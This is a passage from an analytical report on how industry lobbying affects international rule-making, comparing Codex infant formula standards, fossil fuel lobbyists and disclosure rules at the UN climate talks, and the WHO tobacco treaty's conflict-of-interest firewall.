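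Sweetness mattered most in the toddler drinks. Six countries and one industry observer asked for a limit of 14 g of carbohydrate per 100 kcal. The committee chose 12.5 g, but let national authorities allow up to 14 g in drinks with less than 3.0 g of protein. Sugars other than lactose, the natural sugar in milk, should not exceed 2.5 g per 100 kcal. That comes to 3 to 3.5 g in a 200 ml cup, a little less than a teaspoon. Manufacturers should not add sucrose or fructose.

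The standard also prohibits adding ingredients to toddler drinks "with the purpose of imparting or enhancing a sweet taste". The United States and industry representatives had argued that sweetness was subjective and that such a rule was unenforceable. Keeping the rule was probably the health advocates' clearest gain, because it covers sweeteners that do not yet exist as well as sugar. However, a manufacturer can claim to have added a sweet ingredient for some other purpose. Vanilla flavouring also remains allowed in toddler drinks unless a national authority restricts it.

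The last dispute, in March 2023, was about whether the preamble should mention the WHO marketing code. The United States wanted a single paragraph explaining that the standard had two parts. As a compromise, it offered to accept a statement that the committee had considered WHO's policies, but it still opposed asking countries to take the code's recommendations into account. The committee included all of this in the preamble, and nine countries recorded reservations. In November the United States, Panama and Costa Rica repeated theirs, but the Codex Alimentarius Commission (2023) recorded unanimous support for adopting the standard.

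The reference to the code is a mild request that countries take the recommendations into account "as per the national/regional context", with a note that other WHO texts "may" offer further guidance. IBFAN's redraft (2019) used "shall" and named the 2016 resolution, which the final preamble does not mention. IBFAN (2023) still called the reference very important because, it said, opponents of strong national marketing laws had regularly used weak Codex standards against those laws.

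IBFAN had originally wanted Codex to revoke the standard. ISDI applauded the result and called for countries worldwide to implement the standard, according to FoodNavigator's *Codex sets global standards for child formula* (2024). The main benefit to industry may therefore be that toddler drinks, which WHO considers unnecessary, have a recognised international standard at all. The Philippine FDA has since proposed adopting the standard as a technical regulation. Australia and New Zealand's joint food regulator considered aligning its own rules for these drinks with the standard, according to FSANZ's *P1066 Supporting Document 1* (2026).

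This benefit does not prove that lobbying worked. One observer that had opposed the standard told the Commission that market growth had made rules on composition, labelling and marketing necessary. Boatwright and colleagues conclude that wealthy countries and industry dominated the process. That fairly describes attendance, but the adopted text has a stricter sugar rule than exporters wanted and a reference to the marketing code that the United States opposed.

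### Rules on observers and delegates

Codex has several procedures that might limit an industry's influence, beginning with the admission of observers. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Becoming a Codex Observer* explains that the Codex secretariat and the legal offices of FAO and WHO examine each application. The Commission's executive committee also reviews applications from non-governmental organisations without official relations with FAO or WHO, and makes a recommendation to the heads of the two agencies. An organisation that already has such relations receives observer status once it fills in the form. Under an older version of the rules, the Commission could also end the status of an organisation that attended no meetings for four years.

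These checks help keep out organisations that are not serious, but they aren't designed to detect conflicts of interest. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Draft Principles Concerning the Participation of International Non-Governmental Organizations*, the purpose of admitting these organisations is to secure expert information, advice and assistance, all of which a trade association can easily provide. In Baby Milk Action's *To be trustworthy Codex standards should be protected from commercial influence* (2017), campaigners asked Codex to separate business associations from public-interest groups. This would make observers' interests easier to see, but it would not affect company employees in national delegations.

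Codex's published attendance lists can be incomplete. The list for the 2019 session gave no organisation for 11 members of Vietnam's delegation. Boatwright and colleagues searched online and identified five of them as industry personnel, which brought industry's total to 12 of the 21 delegates, or 57%. Silva and colleagues put industry's share of the same delegation at 35%. A disclosure rule would be more useful if it required every delegate to name an employer and any recent industry posts, since the researchers had to reconstruct both.

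Written comments are public too, so researchers know that ISDI asked for the wording "scientifically substantiated". But Boatwright and colleagues could not obtain meeting minutes, and neither study could follow informal talks. Silva and colleagues add that governments prepare their positions at home before each session, in discussions outsiders cannot see. Publishing comments therefore reveals only the lobbying that companies are willing to put in writing.

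Observers face a limit when they propose new work. In 2023 IMACE, a margarine industry association, proposed a reference value for trans fats. No member endorsed the proposal, so it could not go forward under the procedure the committee was testing.

Codex also has a trust fund to help poorer countries take part. Boatwright and colleagues report that in its first 12 years the fund sought $40 million but received $18 million, from 15 member states. Between 2015 and 2019, an average session had about 30 delegations from high-income countries and fewer than five from low-income countries. Of the African countries that attended between 2009 and 2019, 47% came to only one or two of the 11 sessions.

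The shortfall matters because much of the opposition to cross-promotion came from low- and middle-income countries. Some of them, including Cambodia, Laos, Nepal and Tanzania, got help from civil society groups by giving them seats on their delegations, a route companies also use. But these groups are few and depend on donations, while a formula manufacturer can treat attendance as a business expense.

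### Expert advice

Codex can ask independent scientists to assess evidence before governments negotiate. FAO and WHO convene these scientists in expert committees and require them to declare their interests. The Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives, for example, assesses additives and animal drug residues, and a similar body covers nutrition.

These rules do not cover evidence that members and observers bring. During the formula negotiations, supporters of less protein and more carbohydrate relied on a report from an international group that included the Early Nutrition Academy. Nestlé, Danone, Mead Johnson, Abbott and other manufacturers had helped fund the work, but the report's disclosure statement declared no conflicts of interest, according to Boatwright and colleagues. The committee settled on more protein than ISDI had asked for and a lower general carbohydrate limit than the report's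 supporters wanted. Even so, a company can get research into the discussion this way without passing the checks that apply to FAO and WHO's own experts.

Funding could also weaken the expert committees' independence. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that the United States and the EU asked for more money for the committees and raised the possibility of accepting it from non-governmental sources. The Commission recognised that any such money would have to comply with FAO and WHO rules protecting the experts' independence.

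### The ractopamine vote

A dispute over ractopamine at the same session tested how far expert advice and voting can settle disagreements. The drug makes pigs and cattle grow faster and keeps pigs lean. Critics did not want governments to accept meat from treated animals, while exporters wanted an international limit on residues. The expert committee had assessed the drug several times and concluded that residues within the proposed limits, which for muscle was 10 micrograms per kilogram, would not harm human health.

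The limits had been waiting for final adoption since 2010. According to USDA, the remaining opposition rested mainly on consumer concerns rather than science. The EU had banned growth promoters, and imports of meat from animals treated with them, since 1996. The Council of the EU's *Ractopamine* (2012) lists China, India and Russia among the other opponents. More toxicology studies were unlikely to persuade governments that objected to the drug's purpose.

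Ghana asked for a vote, and the EU asked for a secret ballot. Members approved the secret ballot by 92 to 41 and agreed to proceed to a decision by 68 to 64. They then adopted the limits by 69 to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012). If one supporter had voted against them, the vote would have tied at 68–68.

The vote gave exporters an international standard but did not open the European market, because the EU kept its ban on using ractopamine for growth promotion. *Veterinary drug residues in animal-derived foods*, a 2026 review, still contrasts that ban with the Codex limit.

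The dispute over zilpaterol, the cattle drug whose limits opponents had blocked in 2021, ended in a similar way. In November 2023 the Commission reaffirmed that the expert assessment was sound, but the EU, China and others remained opposed. Members then adopted the limits by 88 votes to 49, according to USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023). The Commission made every other decision on standards at that session by consensus, including the one on follow-up formula.

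The option of a vote does not necessarily protect against industry influence. A vote would help against a company that relies on one friendly government to block a rule. With ractopamine, however, consensus benefited the drug's opponents, and the vote removed their power to block the limits. The International Federation for Animal Health (IFAH), which represents makers of animal medicines, welcomed the result in *Codex Alimentarius Breaks Deadlock on Veterinary Medicines* (2012). Majority voting favours whichever side has more governments, regardless of how it won them over. A secret ballot may protect a small country from pressure by a large trading partner, but it also prevents the public from checking how a delegation that included company employees voted.

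## Fossil fuel companies at the UN climate talks

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is the 1992 treaty under which governments negotiate how to limit global warming. Its parties, which include almost every state and the European Union, meet each year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). The meetings are numbered, and the one in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026 was COP31.

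Unlike Codex members, parties to the climate talks cannot vote when consensus fails. Oil-exporting states opposed a majority-voting rule at COP1 in 1995, and the parties have since used draft rules of procedure without one. The presiding officer occasionally overrules a lone objector, as at COP16 in 2010, when Bolivia objected. But a company can generally hold up a decision with the support of a single determined government.

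The UNFCCC has also gone further than Codex on disclosure. Since 2023 it has asked participants about their employers and their relationship with whoever nominated them, and it publishes the answers and any refusals to answer. The climate talks are therefore a good test of what a disclosure rule can achieve.

### Observer, party and overflow badges

The convention allows any organisation "qualified in matters covered by the Convention" to attend as an observer unless at least a third of the parties at the meeting object. The secretariat checks each application and recommends eligible organisations to the COP Bureau, a small group of officials whom the parties elect. The Bureau can admit them provisionally, and the COP makes the final decision. According to UNFCCC's *How to obtain observer status*, the COP has never refused an organisation that the secretariat recommended. The main obstacle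 is the wait, which can last six or seven years.

The admission rules in UNFCCC (2025) exclude for-profit companies. A non-profit association of companies can qualify, so oil and gas firms often attend through trade associations. Applicants must list their donors for the previous two years, but the secretariat keeps the list confidential. Admission is permanent, so an association doesn't have to reapply if its funders change.

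The secretariat groups non-governmental observers into nine constituencies, including business and industry, environmental groups, Indigenous Peoples, trade unions and researchers (Gilliver, 2026, *Who gets a seat at the table?*). The business constituency includes both companies that want faster climate action and companies that want to delay it, so membership is weak evidence of what an association is asking for. The number of non-governmental organisations with observer status grew from 1,376 at COP16 to 3,907 at COP30.

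Observers can submit written views, hold events at the venue and sometimes make statements. The chairs decide how many observers may attend smaller workshops. The UNFCCC secretariat has warned that some admitted organisations were offering clients commercial packages that included a place in the organisation's observer quota.

Governments issue the other two main kinds of badge.

| Badge | Who chooses the holder | Role at the summit |
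|---|---|---|
| Observer | An admitted organisation, within a quota | Can follow open meetings, submit views and hold events, but cannot negotiate |
| Party | A government | Belongs to the official delegation and can negotiate for it |
| Party overflow | A government | Attends as an extra member or guest, outside the main negotiating team |

Under the registration manual in UNFCCC (2023), each government's national focal point, the office that handles its registrations, chooses the delegates and their type of badge, and can replace people until shortly before the session. Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026) reports that earlier summits typically had thousands of participants with overflow badges who were not named on the official lists.

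An overflow badge may be more useful to a lobbyist than an observer badge. Sabido (2026), who campaigns against the industry's presence, writes in *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure* that an overflow badge gives access to private negotiating spaces and areas reserved for governments. Transparency International's *Lack of transparency over lobbying at UN climate talks undermines public trust* reports that nearly 70% of the 1,773 fossil fuel lobbyists whom campaigners identified at COP29 had party or overflow badges, both of which come from governments. Of these, 339 had party badges, which put them on the same footing as a government's own negotiators.

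A limit on observers can therefore lead organisations to seek badges from governments. When the secretariat cut the quotas of organisations from rich countries before COP29, the coordinator of the research constituency warned that more groups would ask governments for overflow badges, according to Climate Home News' *Bigger share of COP29 badges for Global South NGOs upsets rich-country groups*. Governments would then control which groups could attend. A trade association with good contacts in a ministry is likely to get a badge this way more easily than a small charity.

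### The Global Climate Coalition

In the 1990s the Global Climate Coalition was the leading American industry group opposing binding limits on emissions. Its members included trade associations and companies such as Exxon, Shell and Ford, although several companies left before it closed in 2002. Robert Brulle's *Advocating Inaction* (2022) describes how the coalition disputed climate science, commissioned economic studies, ran publicity campaigns and lobbied politicians. The coalition also sent observers to the UN talks, where oil-exporting governments shared its opposition to binding limits.

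The best-known stories of lobbyists working with those governments are about Don Pearlman, a Washington lawyer. Jeremy Leggett, who attended the talks for Greenpeace, described in *The Carbon War* (1999) how Pearlman advised Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates during sessions. Pearlman represented the Climate Council, which had similar aims to the Global Climate Coalition but was a separate group, so these stories are only indirect evidence about the coalition.

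Leggett was an eyewitness but also an opponent. His account is good evidence that a lobbyist tried to influence the talks through friendly delegations, but weak evidence that the lobbying changed those delegations' behavior, because Saudi Arabia and Kuwait depended on oil exports and had strong reasons of their own to resist limits. An experienced lawyer could still have made their resistance more effective, for instance by finding procedural objections that a small delegation would have missed.

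The lobbyists lost the main argument at the talks, whatever help they gave. In December 1997 the parties adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets for industrialised countries. The Global Climate Coalition had campaigned against such targets.

The coalition had more success in Washington. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that bound industrialised countries without also committing developing countries, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The coalition had pressed both objections. President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001. In talking points for a meeting with the coalition that June, State Department officials wrote that Bush had done so partly because of the coalition's input. Greenpeace later obtained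 the document through a freedom of information request.

This is stronger evidence than the stories about Pearlman because it comes from the government that made the decision. But officials preparing to meet a lobby group have a reason to flatter it. The rival explanation is also good, since the Senate vote was unanimous and some trade unions opposed the protocol too. The coalition probably reinforced a position that many American politicians would have held anyway.

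The episode also shows that influence can't be judged only by the adopted text. If the coalition helped to keep the United States out of the protocol, it greatly weakened the agreement without changing its text. It would have done so through its home government, where its observer status at the talks made no difference.

### Carbon trading in the Paris Agreement

Companies founded the International Emissions Trading Association (IETA) in 1999 to promote carbon markets, and it wanted the UN to adopt a rule rather than abandon one. The campaign group Global Witness says IETA's members include Exxon, Chevron and BP, and has counted at least 2,769 passes for the association at climate talks since 2003.

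Article 6 of the 2015 Paris Agreement allows countries to trade emission cuts. Suppose Norway pays for cleaner power stations in another country, which reduce emissions by 1 million tonnes. Norway can count that reduction towards its own target if the host country agrees. The host must then add 1 million tonnes back to its accounts, so that the cut isn't counted twice. Article 6 also set up a crediting system under UN supervision. Oil companies have an interest in such trading because a customer who can buy credits may be able to burn more fuel and still meet a target.

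In December 2018, Shell's chief climate change adviser, David Hone, told an IETA event during COP24 in Katowice, Poland, that "we" could take some credit for the existence of Article 6. He said they had written a "straw proposal", a rough draft to start discussion, and that many of its elements had ended up in the Paris Agreement. Parts of a second proposal, for the detailed rules, were appearing in the text at Katowice, he said. The journalist Kate Aronoff reported the remarks in *The Intercept*.

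The statement is useful because Hone described a method as well as a result. But Hone was speaking at an event held by the association whose work was under discussion, and Dür's warning that lobbyists exaggerate their success to impress their members applies. Hone claimed only some of the credit, though campaigners have often repeated the remark as if Shell had written the article.

The association wanted transfers between countries and a crediting system, and the parties adopted provisions for both. But neither idea was distinctive by 2015. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol already allowed countries to trade emission allowances and to earn credits from projects in developing countries, and the EU ran a large carbon market. Brazil wanted to keep and improve Kyoto's crediting system, and it worked with the EU on a joint text during the Paris summit. These governments had their own reasons to want something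 like Article 6 and would probably have sought it even if Shell had not attended.

Some of the wording also reflects the objections of Bolivia and other opponents of carbon markets. The word "market" appears in the final agreement only in the phrase "non-market approaches". Hone's second claim is weaker still, since the Katowice summit ended without agreement on the rules for Article 6. Brazil had objected to provisions against double counting, and the parties did not adopt the main rules until COP26 in 2021.

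There is good evidence that the association supplied ideas, but fairly weak evidence that Article 6 exists because of it. The association may have influenced the article's form more than its existence. To show that, a researcher would need to trace a distinctive provision from the straw proposal into the agreement.

### Counting the lobbyists

Most claims about the industry's power at recent summits are based on attendance rather than episodes like these. The usual source is Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of campaign groups that has counted fossil fuel lobbyists since 2021. Its researchers classify the people on the UNFCCC's list of participants by the organisations they represent.

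| Summit | Fossil fuel lobbyists | Scale of the summit |
|---|---|---|
| COP27 (2022) | More than 600 | |
| COP28 (2023) | About 2,450 | More than 80,000 people |
| COP29 (2024) | 1,773 | About 56,000 people |
| COP30 (2025) | More than 1,600 | Lobbyists were about one in 25 participants |

Gilliver reports that the COP30 figure was 12% higher than the year before. This must refer to the lobbyists' share of participants, because their number fell by about a tenth. The share depends on who counts as a participant. If one in 25 participants was a lobbyist, there were roughly 40,000 participants, fewer than the registration totals that journalists usually quote for these summits.

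The jump in the number of lobbyists between COP27 and COP28 is also hard to interpret. COP28 was an enormous summit in Dubai, a major oil and gas centre, but it was the first at which participants had to answer questions about their affiliations. Some of the extra lobbyists may have attended earlier summits without anyone identifying them as lobbyists.

The coalition counts someone as a lobbyist if it can reasonably assume that their organisation wants to influence policy in the interests of the fossil fuel industry. Gilliver paraphrases the definition as covering organisations that fund or benefit from obstructing climate action. Either version covers far more than oil companies. A person can meet the definition without lobbying anyone at the summit, because the coalition classifies organisations and does not observe what their representatives do.

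Researchers can therefore reach different totals for the same people. For COP30, Sabido used the coalition's data to count 84 fossil fuel lobbyists in EU governments' delegations. Transparency International's *COP Talks* (2026) identified 63 delegates with links to fossil fuel interests across nine member states. Most of the 63 worked for utilities, banks or infrastructure firms rather than oil and gas companies. A gas utility that is also building wind farms may want quite different things than Exxon does.

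The counts can also be too low. Global Witness points out that many delegates don't declare whom they work for. The counts may miss a consultant working for an oil company or a civil servant whose ministry owns one.

The count's main limitation is that it does not show what the lobbyists asked for or whether any negotiator agreed. Grist reported that it was difficult to know how trade groups at COP28 tried to influence the talks after they arrived. Some lobbyists may have had little interest in the treaty text. Sabido reports that lobbyists in European delegations used COP29 to sign gas deals. Such deals give a company a good reason to attend a summit even if it expects to have no effect on the outcome.

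For COP31 the coalition published a different measure, which covered companies and associations whose lobbying the think tank InfluenceMap had scored as obstructing climate policy or notably misaligned with it. Kick Big Polluters Out's *RELEASE* (2026) lists 103 such groups, 60 of them from the fossil fuel industry. The others included banks, food companies and three large technology groups. The emissions-trading association brought 29 people, the Federation of German Industries 23, ExxonMobil 13 and Amazon 12.

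The 103 groups had 501 delegates between them. Governments gave overflow badges to 222 and party badges to 31, so just over half came in national delegations. Another 203 came through non-governmental organisations, and 45 were guests of the host country. These figures are not comparable with the 1,600 lobbyists at COP30. The coalition selected the groups by their record rather than by their industry, so a company with no score could send a large team without being counted.

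COP31 was also unusually large. Carbon Brief counted 92,934 people registered to attend in person, including 16,726 with overflow badges. More than 14,000 were guests of the host country, compared with about 1,000 on the equivalent list for COP30. These registrations were provisional, and the number of people who collected a badge may be lower.

### From a conflict-of-interest policy to disclosure

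Campaigners have long wanted the climate talks to have a firewall against industry influence, like the one in the WHO tobacco treaty. In 2016 and 2017 a group of developing countries, with Ecuador and Venezuela among the most vocal, asked the UNFCCC's parties to consider conflicts of interest among observers. The United States, the EU and Australia resisted. The parties held a workshop on the role of observers in May 2017, but did not adopt a policy or agree on what a conflict of interest was.

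The campaigners tried again in 2022 with a joint submission calling for an "accountability framework" that would include a conflict-of-interest policy. The framework would still have needed agreement among the parties, several of which own oil companies or bring oil company staff to the talks. The secretariat had more freedom to change registration, but Inside Climate News' *UN Adds New Disclosure Requirements For Upcoming COP28* (2023) describes it as having little power to decide anything beyond procedure and logistics. This probably explains why the first reform was a set of questions on the registration form.

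The secretariat announced the questions in June 2023, after a year-long internal review. From COP28 onwards, all participants, including government delegates, had to give their home organisation and their relationship with the body that nominated them. Argus Media's *UNFCCC requires Cop attendees to disclose affiliations* (2023) reports that this included any paid relationship or contract.

The September 2023 registration manual only "encourages" people to provide the information, although news reports described disclosure as mandatory. If people refuse, the secretariat publishes the refusal. At COP29, 6,209 people declined, and Transparency International found that more than 90% of them had badges from national delegations.

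In September 2025 the secretariat added an question asking people outside national delegations who was paying for them to attend COP30 (Climate Home News, 2025). According to UNFCCC's *Changes to the registration system and process*, they could also declare that their participation was in line with the aims of the convention and the Paris Agreement. Both disclosures were optional, though again the secretariat would publish a decision not to answer. They had to select their type of home organisation from a drop-down menu.

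The new questions on funding did not apply to most of the lobbyists who had prompted them. Climate Home News noted that 68% of the lobbyists at COP29 had come through national delegations, which were exempt. Transparency International made the same criticism and asked for mandatory disclosure, binding conflict-of-interest rules and a way to enforce them.

Delegates can also answer the funding question without revealing much, because it covers only the "immediate" source. If an oil company pays its annual fee to a trade association and the association buys the plane ticket, the delegate can presumably name the association as the source. The secretariat asks for a list of donors when an association first applies, so it could provide more informative data by publishing that list and asking for regular updates.

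### What delegates disclosed

Transparency International's *Transparency concerns at COP30* examined the UNFCCC's provisional list of people attending COP30. It found that 54% of people in national delegations either had not disclosed their type of affiliation or had chosen a vague category such as "Guest" or "Other". Russia, Tanzania, South Africa and Mexico had not disclosed an affiliation for any of their delegates with party badges.

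The group's headline, that over half of delegates' affiliations remained unclear, is broader than its method supports. The 54% covers only national delegations, not the thousands of observers. "Guest" may also be an accurate answer for a mayor or scientist whom a government has invited. The figure does not show how many of these people worked for fossil fuel companies. It shows that a journalist reading the list could not tell why a government had brought most of its delegates. That is a serious weakness in a disclosure rule, but it does not establish that there was hidden lobbying.

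At COP29, about 15% of all participants withheld their affiliations, not counting those who gave vague answers. The newer figure covers a different group and includes vague answers, so comparing the two does not show that secrecy has tripled.

*COP31* (Gulati, 2026) reports Transparency International's preliminary finding that 19% of national delegates to COP31 had declined to disclose their relationship with the body that nominated them. The figure was 42% when it included those who called themselves guests. This may be an improvement on COP30's 54%, but that total also included "Other", so part of the difference could come from the method.

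From the answers delegates did give, the same analysis found that Australia, which presided over the negotiations at COP31, had 218 business participants in its delegation, 43 of them with links to the fossil fuel sector. EU member states registered 780 business delegates, 98% of them on overflow badges.

### Whether disclosure changed anything

Disclosure has made the industry's presence easier to study. Campaigners were already counting lobbyists in 2021, but disclosure gave them far better data. In *EU governments at COP31* (Sabido, 2026), the Fossil Free Politics campaign says the new transparency allowed it to analyse each European government's delegation.

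The campaign also credits public pressure with reducing attendance. European governments and the European Commission brought 132 fossil fuel lobbyists to COP28, 116 to COP29 and 84 to COP30. The Commission brought five of the lobbyists at COP28 and has brought none since. It now gives passes only to people from EU institutions, which is the clearest change in behaviour that anyone has linked to the published lists.

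This decline may reflect disclosure, but the summits also got smaller after COP28, and Belém, which hosted COP30, was expensive and difficult to reach. If disclosure alone had caused the fall, it should have continued at COP31. France brought 17 lobbyists, down from 22, and Belgium's numbers also fell. But Italy brought 50, up from 12, after campaigners had written to its government asking it to leave lobbyists at home. This suggests that the effect of publicity depends on whether a government finds it embarrassing.

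Companies could still get people into European delegations after the Commission's decision, because member states continued to issue their own badges. There is no sign that member states took in the people the Commission had turned away, since the member states' total fell from 127 at COP28 to 84 at COP30. But a company that loses a place with the Commission can ask any of the 27 governments for another.

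No one has shown that disclosure changed the text of a climate decision. The number of lobbyists at a summit does not reliably predict its outcome either. COP28 had the highest count on record but produced the first COP decision calling for a transition away from fossil fuels. COP30 had fewer lobbyists and failed to agree on a roadmap for that transition. COP31 ended without agreement on a joint outcome document, according to Bianet's *COP31* (2026), and activists there blamed lobbyists.

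None of this proves that lobbyists had no effect. A few oil-exporting governments can have more influence than any number of lobbyists at the talks, and a company may have done its most important lobbying in a ministry months earlier. To detect an effect of disclosure on the text, researchers would need a case in which negotiators rejected a proposal, or a government withdrew one, after learning who was behind it. The participant lists can't provide such a case because they link people only to employers, whereas Codex's published comments link them to proposals.

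Disclosure is also easy to reverse. *UN Fails to Disclose Company Names on Biodiversity Summit Delegates List* (Sherrington, Carlile and Wear, 2026) reports that the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity removed company affiliations from the list of delegates for its October 2026 summit in Armenia. The journalists still found hundreds of industry representatives, but they had to do more of the work themselves. The UNFCCC's rules rest largely on the secretariat's registration procedures, so a future secretariat could weaken them similarly.

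### The case for keeping energy companies in the room

Supporters of access argue that energy companies will have to carry out much of what governments decide. These companies operate the pipelines that leak methane and employ engineers who know what repairs would cost. At COP28, about 50 oil and gas companies pledged to cut methane emissions from their operations to near zero by 2030. Supporters could cite this pledge as a benefit of involving the companies, but it was voluntary and was not part of the negotiated text, so the companies could have made it without access to negotiating areas.

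Governments can also get some of this knowledge from the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes detailed data on energy costs and emissions. Climate Policy Info Hub notes that it is itself an observer at the talks. The agency is less useful on matters that only a company knows, such as the condition of a particular gas field. Negotiators could ask a company for written evidence on those matters or invite it to a technical workshop.

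Supporters of exclusion face a more difficult problem in deciding whom to exclude. A ban on companies that sell fossil fuels would cover many utilities that are also among the largest investors in renewable power. A ban based on lobbying records, as in the coalition's COP31 analysis, would avoid some of this problem, but it would make access depend on a think tank's judgement of a company's political views. It could also encourage companies to leave their lobbying to associations with vaguer names.

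State-owned companies make the line even harder to draw. They produce more than half of the world's oil, according to Gulati's report from COP31. The governments that own them are parties to the convention, with a right to attend and to object. Sultan Al Jaber, the president of COP28, was both a minister in the United Arab Emirates and the head of its national oil company. A rule that kept out ExxonMobil would not affect delegations from governments that sell oil, and private companies would complain, with some reason, that it singled them out.

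COPs have become trade fairs as well as diplomatic meetings, and much of what companies do there has little to do with negotiation. A business forum at COP31 drew more than 600 chief executives and senior managers. Governments that value these contacts could invite companies to the trade fair without including them in their delegations. Companies would then lose the access to negotiators that critics object to, but could still announce investments and sell equipment.

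The European Commission's practice is close to this. It has negotiated at three summits without fossil fuel representatives in its delegation, and it can still consult companies in Brussels beforehand. This keeps most of the expertise that supporters of access worry about losing. It also lets companies keep lobbying officials at home, which is how the Global Climate Coalition had its greatest success, and a company that persuades those officials doesn't need to travel to the summit. Transparency International's *COP31 begins with trust at stake as integrity safeguards remain missing* (2026) calls for the COP process to adopt basic integrity rules, but rules for a summit wouldn't cover those earlier meetings unless governments applied similar ones at home.

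## How the tobacco treaty keeps the industry out

Climate campaigners wanted to copy the firewall in the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (WHO FCTC). Governments that join the treaty agree to measures such as tobacco taxes, health warnings and advertising bans. It came into force in February 2005 and had 183 parties by March 2026, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026).

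Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty requires each government to protect its tobacco policies from the industry, while separate rules determine who may attend the treaty's Conference of the Parties. The industry's main legal objection concerns the difference between Article 5.3 and the attendance rules.

### The WHO inquiry of 2000

Lawsuits in the United States forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of confidential documents. In 1999 an internal WHO report suggested that these documents contained evidence of efforts to obstruct tobacco control at the UN. WHO's director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, appointed a committee of experts, headed by the Swiss health official Thomas Zeltner, to investigate.

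The committee's report, *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (WHO, 2000), concluded that companies had tried for many years to subvert WHO's work, usually in secret. One of its main sources was a plan Philip Morris executives drew up in Boca Raton, Florida, in November 1988. The plan listed 26 threats to the industry, with WHO's tobacco programme first.

The industry did much of this work through front groups. The International Tobacco Growers' Association (ITGA) claimed to represent farmers, but the documents indicated that tobacco companies funded and directed it. One document described it as a "front for our third world lobby activities at WHO". Philip Morris also used its food companies and general business associations. A year later WHO accused the industry of using the International Life Sciences Institute, which also appears in the Codex attendance lists.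 *WHO says tobacco industry “used” institute to undermine its policies* (2001) reports WHO's allegations that the industry had helped pay for one of the institute's symposiums and tried to influence the topics at another.

The companies also paid experts who appeared to be independent. According to the documents, they secretly funded a temporary adviser to a WHO committee involved in setting pesticide standards. Paul Dietrich, an American lawyer, wrote newspaper articles attacking WHO's priorities and joined a committee of its regional office for the Americas in 1990. The documents show that Dietrich billed British American Tobacco (BAT) a monthly fee during at least part of that appointment. According to a 1991 BAT document, Dietrich persuaded the office to drop tobacco from its priorities for the year. An official at the office disputed this, and Dietrich denied ever working for the industry's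 money.

Tobacco companies put pressure on delegations mostly through developing countries. Their lobbyists told delegates from these countries that tobacco control was a rich country's concern and would ruin farmers. The lobbying was heaviest around the World Health Assemblies of 1986, 1988 and 1992. At the 1992 assembly, companies celebrated a resolution they called the "Malawi Resolution", which led the UN to create a "focal point" for tobacco within its Economic and Social Council. They expected economic arguments to get a better hearing there than at WHO, but the focal point closed before it achieved anything notable.

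These documents are better evidence of what the companies intended than of what they achieved, since tobacco-growing countries had their own reasons to object. The committee accepted that some strategies had failed and that it could not judge whether others had worked. Philip Morris and BAT said WHO had misrepresented their past activities, according to NNBW's *U.N. study denounces tobacco industry campaign against smoking curbs*.

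The companies' secrecy most influenced the rules that followed. A rule that excluded only tobacco companies would have missed most of this activity, because the companies worked through farmers, scientists and friendly governments.

### Article 5.3 and its guidelines

When governments set and carry out tobacco policies, Article 5.3 requires them to guard those policies against the industry's "commercial and other vested interests", acting within their own national law. The article is a single sentence and has no detail on what protection involves, so the parties adopted guidelines in November 2008.

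The WHO FCTC's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* start from the principle that the industry's interests conflict with the aims of public health policy in a way that nobody can reconcile. The stated reason is that tobacco is addictive and kills people. The principle goes further than most conflict-of-interest rules, which assume people can manage a conflict once they have disclosed it.

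Governments should therefore deal with the industry only when strictly necessary to regulate it. Where possible, they should do so in public, for instance at a hearing, or publish a record of the contact. They should refuse partnerships, voluntary agreements, draft laws and money from the industry, except payments that the law requires, such as legal settlements. No one who works for the industry should sit on a government body that makes health policy or in a delegation to the conference. The same restrictions apply to state-owned tobacco companies.

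Suppose a health ministry wants to limit an additive in cigarettes. It can require manufacturers to report how much of the additive they use, and it can hold a public hearing on the limit. It should not accept a manufacturer's draft of the regulation, a promise to reduce the additive voluntarily, or money to train inspectors. This way, the ministry gets the information it needs without coming to depend on the company.

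Article 5.3 is legally binding, but the guidelines are recommendations that governments follow "to the extent possible" under their own law. Some governments have put them into practice. The Norwegian government, for example, has published Nordic guidance that repeats the "strictly necessary" test for officials.

### Admitting and reviewing observers

The conference's rules of procedure require the parties to take Article 5.3 into account when they decide whom to admit as observers. A non-governmental organisation's aims must also conform with the "spirit, purpose and principles" of the treaty. An association that campaigns against tobacco taxes would probably fail this test even if it took no money from a tobacco company.

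The conference's elected Bureau reviews applications for observer status and makes recommendations. Since 2018 it has used a list of grounds for refusal, any one of which is enough. A non-governmental organisation is ineligible if it works in only one country, has taken money from the tobacco industry, has a vested interest in it or is affiliated with it. An intergovernmental organisation is ineligible if its work does not help to implement the treaty, or if there is evidence of tobacco industry funding or a vested interest.

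Ten organisations applied for observer status in 2025. In WHO FCTC's *Applications for the status of observer to the Conference of the Parties* (2025), the Bureau recommended admitting three: the African Tax Administration Forum, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, and Economics for Health, a research group at Johns Hopkins University. It recommended rejecting the other seven but gave a single list of possible grounds for all of them, so the report does not show how many had links to the industry and how many were simply national organisations.

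The parties to a related treaty on tobacco smuggling, the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, have gone further. The criteria in WHO FCTC's *Applications for the status of observer to the Meeting of the Parties* (2024) also exclude organisations with ties to "any other commercial entity with a vested interest", which could include a firm that sells equipment for tracking cigarettes.

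The conference can review observer status at any regular session and withdraw it. WHO FCTC's *Review of accreditation of nongovernmental organizations with the status of observer* (2025) describes the latest review, in which the secretariat sent a questionnaire to all 29 accredited non-governmental organisations. All of them replied and none declared a conflict of interest, so the Bureau recommended keeping them all.

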